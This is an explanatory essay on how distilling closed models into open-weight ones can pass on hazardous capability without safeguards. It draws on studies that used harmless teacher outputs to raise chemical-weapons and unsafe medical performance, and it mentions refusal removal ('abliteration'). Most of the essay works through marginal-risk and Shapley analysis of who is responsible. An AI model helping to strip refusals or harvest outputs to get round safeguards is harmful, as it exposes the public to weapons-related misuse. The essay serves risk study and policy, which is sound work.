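# When an open model becomes dangerous by learning from a closed one: who answers for the risk

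## How one model's outputs can make another model dangerous

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap models out of large ones. It raises a safety problem when the teacher and student have different owners. A company may keep its strongest model on its own servers and block dangerous requests, while someone else trains a freely downloadable model on its answers. The downloadable model may then gain some of the original's skill but few of its safeguards. If it helps someone do harm, people can blame whoever published it, the company that supplied the answers, or whoever did the training.

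Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, deliberately made a model of this kind as a test. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, in a version that other people had already altered so that it never refused. It would answer questions about producing chemical weapons, but it was too weak in science to answer them well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic offers only as a hosted service, was better at chemistry and had safeguards against such questions. The researchers asked Claude only how to make harmless substances, saved the answers and trained Llama on them. The retrained Llama did much better on the hazardous tasks, though it closed only about two-fifths of the gap between its earlier performance and that of Claude with its safeguards bypassed. The researchers graded written instructions,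 not laboratory work.

On its own, the Llama model would comply with harmful requests but lacked the chemistry knowledge to fulfil them well. Claude's answers were innocuous chemistry notes, and Claude would refuse the researchers' harmful requests unless they found a way around its safeguards. The added danger came from training the Llama model on those answers, so it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

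### Open weights, closed services and safeguards

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and retrain. It may also be open source, a separate term meaning that the developer publishes the source code. A closed model's weights stay with its provider, and customers can use the model only through a hosted service. They commonly do so through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts and receive outputs.

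Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it tends to decline harmful requests. Other safeguards against misuse, such as output filters, customer monitoring and checks on who may open an account, are separate software and procedures that a provider runs around the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusal training, and can remove it through a procedure that hobbyists call abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that safeguards on open weights are "effectively meaningless". That is a fair description for a determined misuser, but a casual user who never tries to remove the refusals will still encounter them.

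### How distillation works

Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the technique to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained a small classifier on labels produced by a larger one and found that it kept much of the larger model's knowledge. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the terms "teacher" for the larger model and "student" for the smaller one. By 2019, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had a distilled language model that was 40 percent smaller than its teacher and reached 97 percent of its performance.

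A company that distils its own model can look inside the teacher. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) explains, it can train the student on the teacher's internal activations or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible output. An outsider usually gets only text. The outsider therefore writes a large number of prompts, sends them through the API, stores the replies, and trains the student to reproduce them. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, set this out formally. Given prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the teacher's replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$, training searches for the student parameters $\phi$ that minimise

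$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's reply. The sum is large when the student finds the teacher's replies improbable and shrinks as the student comes to imitate them. Nothing else enters into it. If the stored replies contain no refusals, no term in the sum rewards the student for refusing.

A student can learn from the teacher's chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads up to an answer, as well as from finished answers. Many providers hide this reasoning partly to prevent that. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and train the student on the grades.

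Distillation does not copy the whole teacher model. Helen Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, distinguished it from theft of the weights in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She explained that a thief with the weights has the model itself, while a distiller has training data that speeds up or replaces only some phases of building one. This distinction matters for responsibility as well as for trade secrets, because the student's final ability depends on the teacher's outputs, the base model (the model the distiller starts from), and the distiller's computing power and skill.

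### What passes to the student

A model trained on another model's outputs learns skills from them, and those skills can extend beyond the subject of the prompts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a model that trains on many harmless coding answers and may pick up abilities that are also useful for attacking computer systems.

Filters, monitoring and account checks cannot pass, because they are not in the text. They stay on the provider's servers when the replies leave.

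A student model could in principle learn to imitate its teacher's refusals, but a distiller who collects useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. Jahan and Sun tested this for about twelve dollars. They treated Meditron-7B, a small medical model, as if it were closed, gathered 25,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs from it and trained an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters on them. The student reproduced the teacher's medical answers well. On prompts designed to draw out dangerous medical content, it gave unsafe replies 86 percent of the time, against 66 percent for the teacher and 46 percent for the base model before training. Meditron itself failed on two prompts in three, so it can't stand in for a heavily guarded commercial system. The comparison with the base model is more telling, because it shows that harmless medical training made the Llama model less safe.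 *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety also fell across several model families, though its experiments used only a light form of retraining (one that adjusts a small set of added parameters) and automated judges of harm.

A student can pick up more than skill from its teacher, though. *Imprinting* (2026) examines students that learned only from correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. When these students had to choose between an operational goal and human welfare, they leaned in different directions depending on which teacher had supplied the answers. Developers can also distil safety behaviour deliberately. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers steered a teacher into refusing nearly everything, and the students they trained from it took on its safety behaviour without its tendency to refuse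 harmless requests. A developer distilling a model can therefore train for refusals, but should expect to lose some if they ignore them, and can easily remove them on purpose.

### Who takes part

Four parties contribute to the harm. The developer of the open base model trains it and publishes the weights. The closed provider runs the teacher model and sells access to it. The distiller collects the teacher's outputs and trains the student on them. The misuser uses the student to cause harm, and may be the distiller or someone who has never dealt with either company.

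The base developer, the provider and the distiller know different things when they act. The base developer often publishes its model before the most useful teacher exists. The provider sees prompts and replies, each of which may look innocent, but does not see the training run. Only the distiller can see both the exchanges and the training run. Cloud platforms, routing services and resellers of access may also stand between the distiller and the provider. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats these intermediaries as a separate supply chain.

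These roles combine in three ways that call for separate treatment, because the open weights do different work in each.

In third-party retraining, someone takes a base model that another organisation has released and trains it on a closed model's outputs. In the Llama experiment, for example, Meta supplied the base model, Anthropic supplied the teacher, and the researchers did the distilling. A different party can fill each of the four roles, and the base developer may have tested its model honestly and found it safe. Even if the distiller keeps the student secret, this is still third-party retraining, because the distiller needed the published weights to begin.

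With a published student, a laboratory distils a closed model into its own base model and releases the result for download. The base developer and the distiller are then the same organisation, which knows, or could know, what went into the model before releasing it. The best-known alleged example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. NDTV also quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally before Fable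 had been available long enough to distil. The commentator's claim is thin evidence against the charge, but Kratsios's post is also an assertion, so K3 is best treated as a disputed example.

A private student is a model that a laboratory or a state distils into its own base and does not release. It involves no open weights, so a rule against publishing weights would not affect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It warns that such laboratories could feed the skills they extract into military and surveillance systems, and that the risk multiplies if they also publish the students. Real examples are hard to tie to private students. CNAS points to a Chinese military psychological warfare unit that worked with a firm on a system powered by DeepSeek, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the unit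 may not have needed a private student.

The owner of a private student model can later release it, and other developers can then use it as the base for a new model or as a teacher to distil from. CNAS makes a similar point about China, where one developer's gains from an American model become available to others who distil from that developer's models.

### Authorized and adversarial distillation

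The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up to work on safety, classifies distillation by whether it is permitted. It defines authorized distillation as distillation within a company or from an open model under a permissive licence. In adversarial distillation, the distiller gets only the teacher model's outputs, often through covert or indirect access, and often breaks the developer's terms of use.

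Much distillation fits neither description well. Academics routinely train models on the outputs of commercial ones, and Toner says that people in the field largely accept this as long as the academics don't intend to compete with the provider. According to Techzine, OpenAI invited developers in October 2024 to distil its leading models through its API and gave them instructions. CNAS defines adversarial distillation narrowly, as unauthorized extraction from American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction or direction. This would exclude a domestic criminal group, no matter what its student model could do. For thinking about risk, it is more useful to define adversarial distillation broadly, as distillation from a closed model without the provider's authorization, usually by evading the provider's access rules.

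Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, thinks the phrase "distillation attack" puts the blame in the wrong place. In *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, he argues that distillation is standard practice, and that some Chinese laboratories did wrong by faking identities and tricking APIs into giving up reasoning that the provider meant to hide. He would call that "jailbreaking or abuse". He notes that terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models, but that providers have rarely enforced this. Elon Musk, testifying under oath, answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert also doubts that anyone can say where distillation ends. If a team uses a GPT model to produce data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the tool over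 a vast number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result, it is unclear whether the new model is distilled from GPT. He worries that a loose answer could expose researchers to legal risk for using almost any open-weight model.

Lambert builds open models and has a stake in the answer, as do the Forum's members. He seems to be right about the word, since a label that covers both a PDF converter and a network of fraudulent accounts is a poor guide to either. But when he locates the wrong in the access rather than the training, he addresses fair dealing between companies, not the danger of the student model. Someone with one honest, paid account could collect harmless chemistry answers much as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, and the student would be no safer for it. A laboratory might also obtain a million replies by fraud and use them only to build a better spreadsheet assistant.

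The public argument mixes two complaints, often within the same document. The commercial complaint is that a rival can cheaply copy what the provider spent heavily to develop. The safety complaint is that the student model can gain the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic makes both complaints, and OpenAI explicitly separates safety risks from "intellectual property concerns". A student that kept all of its teacher's safeguards would still take customers from the provider. A licence fee would compensate the provider, but a student without safeguards would be just as able to help with a weapon. The question of who answers for the risk concerns the safety complaint, and copying is relevant only where a rule against it would also keep dangerous capabilities out of the student.

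## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Before people can decide who answers for a dangerous student model, they need some measure of how much danger each side added. AI companies and policymakers usually use marginal risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define the marginal risk of an open-weight release as the extent to which it increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Write $R$ for expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed. The marginal risk of a release or service $X$, measured against a baseline $B$, is

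$$MR(X \mid B) = R(B \text{ with } X) - R(B).$$

The formula subtracts rather than divides because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of added harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The definition leaves the choice of baseline $B$ fairly open. With distillation, this choice can change the answer severalfold, because the baseline for the open weights may or may not include the closed model they will learn from.

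### The question behind the measure

The idea of marginal risk grew out of an argument about whether companies should publish weights at all. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, an earlier policy brief had urged people to judge open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a method for assessing the additional risk society faces because open models exist. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and researchers who ignore the internet will reach a very different conclusion from those who consider it.

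Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged that the open models of early 2024 added little to the risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because an amateur could use a fine-tuned open model to depict a particular person.

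They also note that the method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so it can't settle on its own whether a developer should publish, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has yet thought of.

Another limit is that comparisons of open and closed models usually treat the closed model as an alternative source of the same help, whereas in distillation it helps create the open model. If a misuser could get that help through an API anyway, the open weights add little. Kapoor and colleagues told analysts to examine how well an API's safeguards work before assuming that a closed release is safer. Including the closed model in the baseline as an alternative lowers the marginal risk of the weights, but including it as an input to the open model raises that risk. The formula can handle both cases, since Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, but an analyst who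 thinks of the API only as a rival product will adjust the figure in the wrong direction.

### One harm, two marginal risks

Suppose there is one open base model and one closed model with an API, and someone has estimated the expected harm over a given period in each of four possible worlds.

| Open weights | API | Expected harm | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | Textbooks, search engines and human skill |
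| Yes | No | 3 | Misusers also run the open model with its refusals removed |
| No | Yes | 2 | Misusers also get some help past the provider's safeguards |
| Yes | Yes | 12 | Misusers can also train the open model on the closed model's outputs |

The numbers have no empirical basis. They only illustrate the pattern that makes distillation troubling, in which the two models combined are much worse than either alone. The Llama experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues gives some reason to expect this pattern, though it did not measure harm.

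Without the API, publishing the weights raises expected harm from 1 to 3, a marginal risk of 2. With the API available, publishing them raises it from 2 to 12, a marginal risk of 10. The API's marginal risk is 1 without the weights (2 − 1) and 9 with them (12 − 3). All four figures are correct, so a base developer who published before the API existed can honestly report 2 for the weights, and a critic who assesses them after the API's release can report 10.

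Call a model's marginal risk "last-in" when the baseline already contains everything else. The two last-in figures, 10 and 9, sum to 19, yet the two models together raised expected harm by only 11. If each company instead measures its model as though it had arrived first, the figures are 2 and 1, which sum to 3 and leave 8 units unexplained. Those 8 units are the interaction, the harm that appears only when both models are available:

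$$R(\text{both}) - R(\text{weights only}) - R(\text{API only}) + R(\text{neither}) = 12 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 8.$$

Withdrawing either model would remove all 8 units, so each last-in figure includes the whole interaction, and adding the two figures counts it twice.

The interaction also measures how much the choice of baseline matters. If the interaction were zero, the weights would have the same marginal risk with or without the API. It can also be negative. Suppose the two models offered the same help and nobody distilled, so that harm with both was only 3. The interaction would be −1, and the weights would add 1 unit of harm with the API available but 2 without it. Most people have this situation in mind when they say that an open release adds little to what is already available.

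A last-in figure is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw something, provided that everything else stays the same. Withdrawing the weights, if anyone could, would prevent 10 units of harm. But that is different from saying that the model is responsible for 10 units, and if people say this about both models, they will assign more harm than there is.

### Dividing the interaction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up. It takes every order in which the contributors could have arrived, works out what each one adds on arrival, and averages the results. Two contributors have only two possible orders. If the weights come first, they add 2 and the API then adds 9. If the API comes first, it adds 1 and the weights then add 10. The Shapley shares are therefore

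$$\text{weights: } \frac{2 + 10}{2} = 6, \qquad \text{API: } \frac{1 + 9}{2} = 5,$$

and they sum to the 11 units that the two models added. Put another way, each model keeps the harm it would have added alone and takes half of the interaction, giving 2 + 4 and 1 + 4.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole amount.
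- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any combination gets a share of zero.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- Additivity: when two separate results are added together, each contributor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two results.

In the example, additivity lets us split the 11 units into 2 that need only the weights, 1 that needs only the API and 8 that need both. The null-player condition assigns the 2 units to the weights and the 1 unit to the API, which is uncontroversial. Symmetry then requires an equal split of the remaining 8, because removing either model eliminates all of them.

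Symmetry makes sense if the figures contain everything relevant about the contributors, but they omit much that matters for blame. One company may have known what distillers were doing while the other had no way of knowing, or one may have had a cheap precaution available or produced much larger benefits. No calculation from the table can account for these differences, because the table doesn't include them. Weighted versions of Shapley's rule drop the symmetry condition. If a regulator had reasons to hold the provider three times as answerable for the interaction, the open weights would get 2 + 2 = 4 and the API 1 + 6 = 7, which also sum to 11. An equal split is a convention that people can adopt when they have no better reason for an unequal one, and it doesn't show that the two companies are equally to blame.

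The shares also depend on whom the analyst lists as a contributor. The calculation above leaves out the distiller. Suppose the 8 units depend on the distiller as well as the two models, and the distiller adds no other harm. Splitting the 8 equally three ways brings the totals to 4.67 units for the weights, 3.67 for the API and 2.67 for the distiller. The person who deliberately built the dangerous model ends up with the smallest share. Adding the cloud company that rented out the computers would reduce these shares to 4, 3 and 2 and give the company 2, though nobody would have acted differently.

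### When each model has a substitute

The example so far has one base and one API, but in reality distillers can choose among several of each. Suppose another developer publishes a second open base that serves every misuser and distiller as well as the first, so that having both does no more harm than having one. Expected harm with the API is still 12, and it would remain 12 if either base were removed, so the last-in marginal risk of each base is now 0. The API's last-in marginal risk is still 9.

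Three contributors can arrive in six orders. The API comes first in two of them and adds 1. In the other four at least one base is already there, and the API adds 9. Its Shapley share is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times 9}{6} = 6.33.$$

The two bases divide the remaining 4.67 units, or 2.33 each.

The reverse happens with one base and two interchangeable APIs. The base adds 2 in the two orders where it comes first and 10 in the other four, so its share is 44/6, or 7.33. Each API has a share of 1.83 and a last-in marginal risk of 0. With two bases and two APIs, the last-in marginal risk is 0 for all four models.

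| Models available | Last-in, each base | Last-in, each API | Shapley share, each base | Shapley share, each API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 base, 1 API | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 bases, 1 API | 0 | 9 | 2.33 | 6.33 |
| 1 base, 2 APIs | 10 | 0 | 7.33 | 1.83 |
| 2 bases, 2 APIs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

In the last row, four companies can each truthfully report that their model has no marginal risk, although the four models together raised expected harm by 11. Each company assumes that the other three will carry on, and if they do, withdrawing alone would change nothing. Because each report relies on this assumption, the four reports can't be added up to show that the models are harmless together.

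*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with an asbestos case. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can point out that the worker would have fallen ill even if that company had provided protection. Some courts would still hold every company liable.

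Several developers can each add little marginal risk while together making a catastrophe very likely, even if none of them is certain to cause one. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that institutions use the concept to justify unacceptable risks. The discussion turned to whether each of a few leading developers must account for a sizeable fraction of the total risk. A counterexample is three developers who each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Any two of them together produce a 96 percent chance, and the third raises it only to 99.2 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that its withdrawal would lower the risk by just 3.2 percentage points.

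Shapley shares avoid the row of zeros, but they are a poor measure of guilt because they shift towards whichever side is scarcer. If one developer publishes two copies of the same base model under different names, the combined share of its models falls from 6 to 4.67. The harm is unchanged, and uploading a duplicate hardly makes the developer less blameworthy.

Companies already use this reasoning in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025, and that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under Meta's policy, which set the strictest test, a model reached the "critical" risk threshold only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that model. An open base model with a good substitute could never meet that condition, however dangerous it became after distillation.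 Microsoft's policy considered what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this for making Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both said the companies might lower the safeguards on their own models if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. Anthropic reasoned that the increase in risk attributable to it would then be small, and promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

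According to Williams and colleagues, such a change would leave the risk of misuse the same only if bad actors knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold. Two open base models may come close to meeting it, because a distiller needs only one, but a closed model and an open one may not meet it at all. Suppose a provider loosens its safeguards because an open model without safeguards is now about as capable overall. If the two models have different strengths, distillers can use the provider's newly available answers to fill the gaps in the open one.

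Perfect substitutes are also rarer than the example suggests. If one base model is cheaper to train or better known than another, its marginal risk is small but not zero. Outsiders would find it hard to check a company's claim either way. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to determine what their own models can do, and know even less about their competitors' models and safeguards.

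### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline leaves out AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario without large language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. In the example this baseline is 1, and the models together add 11. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline and contrasts it with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they use. A pre-AI baseline shows the total, but not how much of the 11 comes from the weights. A developer who wants to know what its own release will change needs some kind of post-AI baseline, which could be the models available on release day, the models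 it expects within a year, or a world in which the other side takes due care.

A release-day baseline has the advantage that people can test the other models, since they already exist. For open weights, though, it quickly goes out of date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a stronger teacher often exists on the day a base comes out. Even stronger ones will follow, and nobody can recall the weights. In the example, a base published before the API has a marginal risk of 2 on release day and 10 once the API opens, even though its weights have not changed.

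Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recognise part of this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They accept that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow. They tell developers to assess the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights through further training, and they recommend new tests after material changes to the training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. The developer makes all of these changes itself. The list omits another company's launch of a better teacher model, which could matter more than any of them.

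A release-day baseline is less of a problem for an API provider, as long as the provider keeps updating it. The provider can restrict or withdraw its service, so it can measure the API's marginal risk again whenever a better open base model appears. But it cannot take back answers that distillers have already stored, so measuring only after a distillation campaign would be too late.

A forecast a year ahead suits weights better, because they remain in circulation while other models improve. But the forecast will include new rival base models as well as new teachers. Expecting a new teacher raises the marginal risk of the weights from 2 to 10, while expecting an equally good rival base model as well lowers it to 0. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

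The better rule is to count expected teachers and leave out expected rival bases. Future teachers will exist whether or not the developer publishes its weights, and the weights could become dangerous by learning from them. An expected rival base only gives the developer an excuse to publish, and the expectation may come true because developers act on it. If two base developers each publish because they expect the other to, both forecasts prove correct and each developer reports a marginal risk of 0, even though expected harm has risen from 2 to 12.

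A reasonable objection to this rule is that if the rival really is going to publish regardless, a developer that ignores this will overstate what it can achieve by holding back, and the public will lose the benefits of its model for nothing. The developer can deal with this by waiting until the rival's weights are out, when they belong in the baseline as a fact. It would give up its head start, which is a real but limited commercial loss, whereas a release based on a mistaken forecast is permanent.

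A due-care baseline measures what the weights would add if the provider took reasonable precautions against distillation. Suppose those precautions would cut harm in the world with both models from 12 to 5 and leave the other figures unchanged. The weights would then have a marginal risk of 3 (5 − 2), and the other 7 units would come from the provider's failure to take care. This seems fair, since a company should not have to answer for others' negligence. But it is a bad forecast if the provider is in fact careless, because releasing the weights would then add 10 (12 − 2).

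Both sides can use the same argument. Suppose precautions by the base developer would also have cut the 12 to 5. The provider can then report a marginal risk of 2 (5 − 3) for its API. If neither company takes precautions, expected harm is 12, but the two reports account for only 5 of the 11 added units. People must also agree on what care each side owes to use this baseline, and that is a large part of the dispute. The baseline can help divide responsibility only after someone has set a standard of care.

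A base developer deciding whether to publish should therefore use as its baseline the APIs that exist now and those it can reasonably expect within a year, assuming their safeguards work as well as they are likely to in practice. A provider should use the open weights that are public today and repeat the measurement as open models improve. Both should state the baseline next to the figure, because a marginal risk of 2 can't be interpreted without it.

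### How small increases compound

Even a sensible baseline will cause trouble if it moves with every release. Bengio and colleagues warn that the marginal risks of successive releases can compound into a large total increase, even when each looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It especially criticizes judging an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

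Suppose expected harm is 12 and a rule permits any release that raises it by no more than 5 percent of its current level. The first release may add 0.6. If every release uses its full allowance, expected harm reaches 19.5 after ten releases and 31.8 after twenty, even though each release complies with the rule. With a fixed allowance of 0.6 per release, expected harm would grow more slowly but still reach 18 after ten releases and 24 after twenty.

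Older industries usually avoid this by judging risk against a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most mature safety-critical industries check whether a system meets predefined criteria for acceptable risk within a stable baseline, while many AI organisations increasingly rely on differences from a baseline they choose. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

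Distillation makes the increments harder to see, because companies that test their models separately will miss the interaction. Suppose a new base raises the harm from open weights alone from 3 to 3.3, and a new API raises the harm from the API alone from 2 to 2.2. The two companies report increases of 0.3 and 0.2. If the new base is also a better student and the new API a better teacher, the interaction might grow from 8 to 10. Expected harm with both would then rise by 2.5 to 14.5, and the two reports would cover only a fifth of the increase.

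Companies could detect a gradual rise in risk by testing the models together and by reporting both the latest increase and the total increase over a fixed pre-AI baseline. But the total depends on other companies' models, and no developer has much reason to calculate it. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise is especially likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors risk across the industry.

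## What experiments show about each side's contribution

The harm figures in the two-by-two table above were invented. Experiments can replace some of them with measurements, but so far researchers have mostly measured what models can write, which is very different from measuring harm. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues comes closest to measuring each side's contribution. Besides training one Llama model on Claude's harmless answers, they tried other base models, newer teachers, different training data and no teacher.

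### How the researchers scored the models

Each model wrote answers to the same eight chemical-weapons tasks. The researchers expressed the student's improvement as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$PGR = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m(W)$ is the weak base model's score before training, $m(S)$ is the strong model's score, and $m(F)$ is the base model's score after fine-tuning. If these scores are 1, 3 and 1.8, the fine-tuned model has gained 0.8 of a possible 2 points, so its PGR is 40 percent. The researchers averaged PGR over the tasks.

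Refusals had little effect on the result, because the base models had already stopped refusing and the researchers bypassed Claude's safeguards when they measured its score. The percentage therefore measures skill rather than willingness.

Grading the answers was harder. An existing rubric counted technical keywords, but an answer can contain all the right words and still be useless because of one wrong temperature. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the rubric caught only 10.5 percent of them. They therefore developed a method they call anchored comparison, in which another AI model compares each part of an answer with reference answers and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means equal quality. This method caught 50.9 percent.

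Chemical weapons experts then judged 120 pairs of answers, drawn from four of the eight tasks. The anchored comparison matched the experts' choice 88 percent of the time, and the rubric 75 percent. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched it 72 percent of the time, which makes 88 percent look less impressive. However, the researchers controlled for length in nearly all their experiments, so the students could not score better just by writing more. A grader that misses half of the planted mistakes will still sometimes reward instructions that would fail.

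The main result depends considerably on the grading method. Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8 percent of the gap when graded by anchored comparison and 61.5 percent when graded by the rubric. The lower figure is more trustworthy because anchored comparison agreed better with the experts. All the percentages below come from anchored comparisons.

Closing the whole gap would not bring a student model to expert level either, because the strong model that defines 100 percent was well short of good published chemistry. In a separate check on harmless chemistry, published procedures that experts had vetted scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama scored 0.8.

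### Changing the base, the teacher and the data

Kaunismaa and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate the open model's contribution from the closed model's. Claude 4 Opus is a later and stronger Anthropic model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base: Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher and kind of training data | 24.7% or 38.8% |
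| Teacher: Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 4 Opus | Base and subject of the questions | 38.8% or 71.1% |
| Source of training text: the base's own outputs or textbooks, with no teacher | Base and approximate amount of text | Small or negative |
| Training data: harmless or harmful | Base and teacher | 33.7% or 50.9% |
| Provider's filters: absent or strong | Base, but not the questions | 47.2% or 49.0% |

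With the same teacher, the smallest base closed the smallest share of its gap and the largest Llama closed the largest, with models from Google and Alibaba in between. A better base therefore seems to make a better student. But a higher PGR need not mean a larger gain, because each base has its own gap. In an invented example, the teacher scores 3, the small base 0.5 and the large one 1.5. Closing 24.7 percent of the small model's gap adds 0.62 points, while closing 38.8 percent of the large model's gap adds 0.58. The small model gains slightly more but still finishes far behind, at 1.12 against 2.08.

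Changing the teacher had a larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 38.8 percent to 71.1 percent when Claude 4 Opus supplied the answers, and each newer teacher in both the Anthropic and OpenAI families improved the result. The 71.1 percent is calculated with the older teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the strong model, so it does not mean that the student came close to Claude 4 Opus. On one task the student did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a PGR of about 180 percent.

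Meta had not changed the Llama weights. The same weights produced a more dangerous student because another company had released a better model. This is direct evidence of the problem with release-day baselines, at least for written chemistry skill. A test of Llama on its publication date would have missed much of the later gain, even if it had included distillation from the best teacher then available.

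The comparison without a teacher matters most for judging how much each side contributed. To test whether further training of any kind would improve the base models without Claude, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same models on roughly similar amounts of text that the models had written themselves, and separately on open chemistry textbooks. The models improved slightly or got worse. For these models and tasks, most of the gain depended on the stronger teacher.

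That may not hold for every skill. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compared students trained for financial reasoning. A student that learned from its own outputs scored as well as one that learned from a stronger Chinese model. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that serves the finance industry, and results on finance questions are weak evidence about weapons. Still, the result suggests that a base model may have abilities that training can bring out without a better teacher. If a future base model had a dangerous skill in this way, a distiller would not need the closed API, and much more of the added risk would come from the weights and the training.

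In the chemistry experiment, the teacher seems to have taught Llama some new facts as well as bringing out what it already knew. For four of the tasks, the researchers checked whether the model's answers contained a correct sequence of reactions. After training, the share of answers with a correct sequence rose from 0 to 11 percent on one task, fell from 23 percent to 0 on another, and hardly changed on the other two. Llama had therefore gained some facts and lost others. When the researchers supplied the correct sequence, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one, which suggests that its general chemistry ability also improved somewhat.

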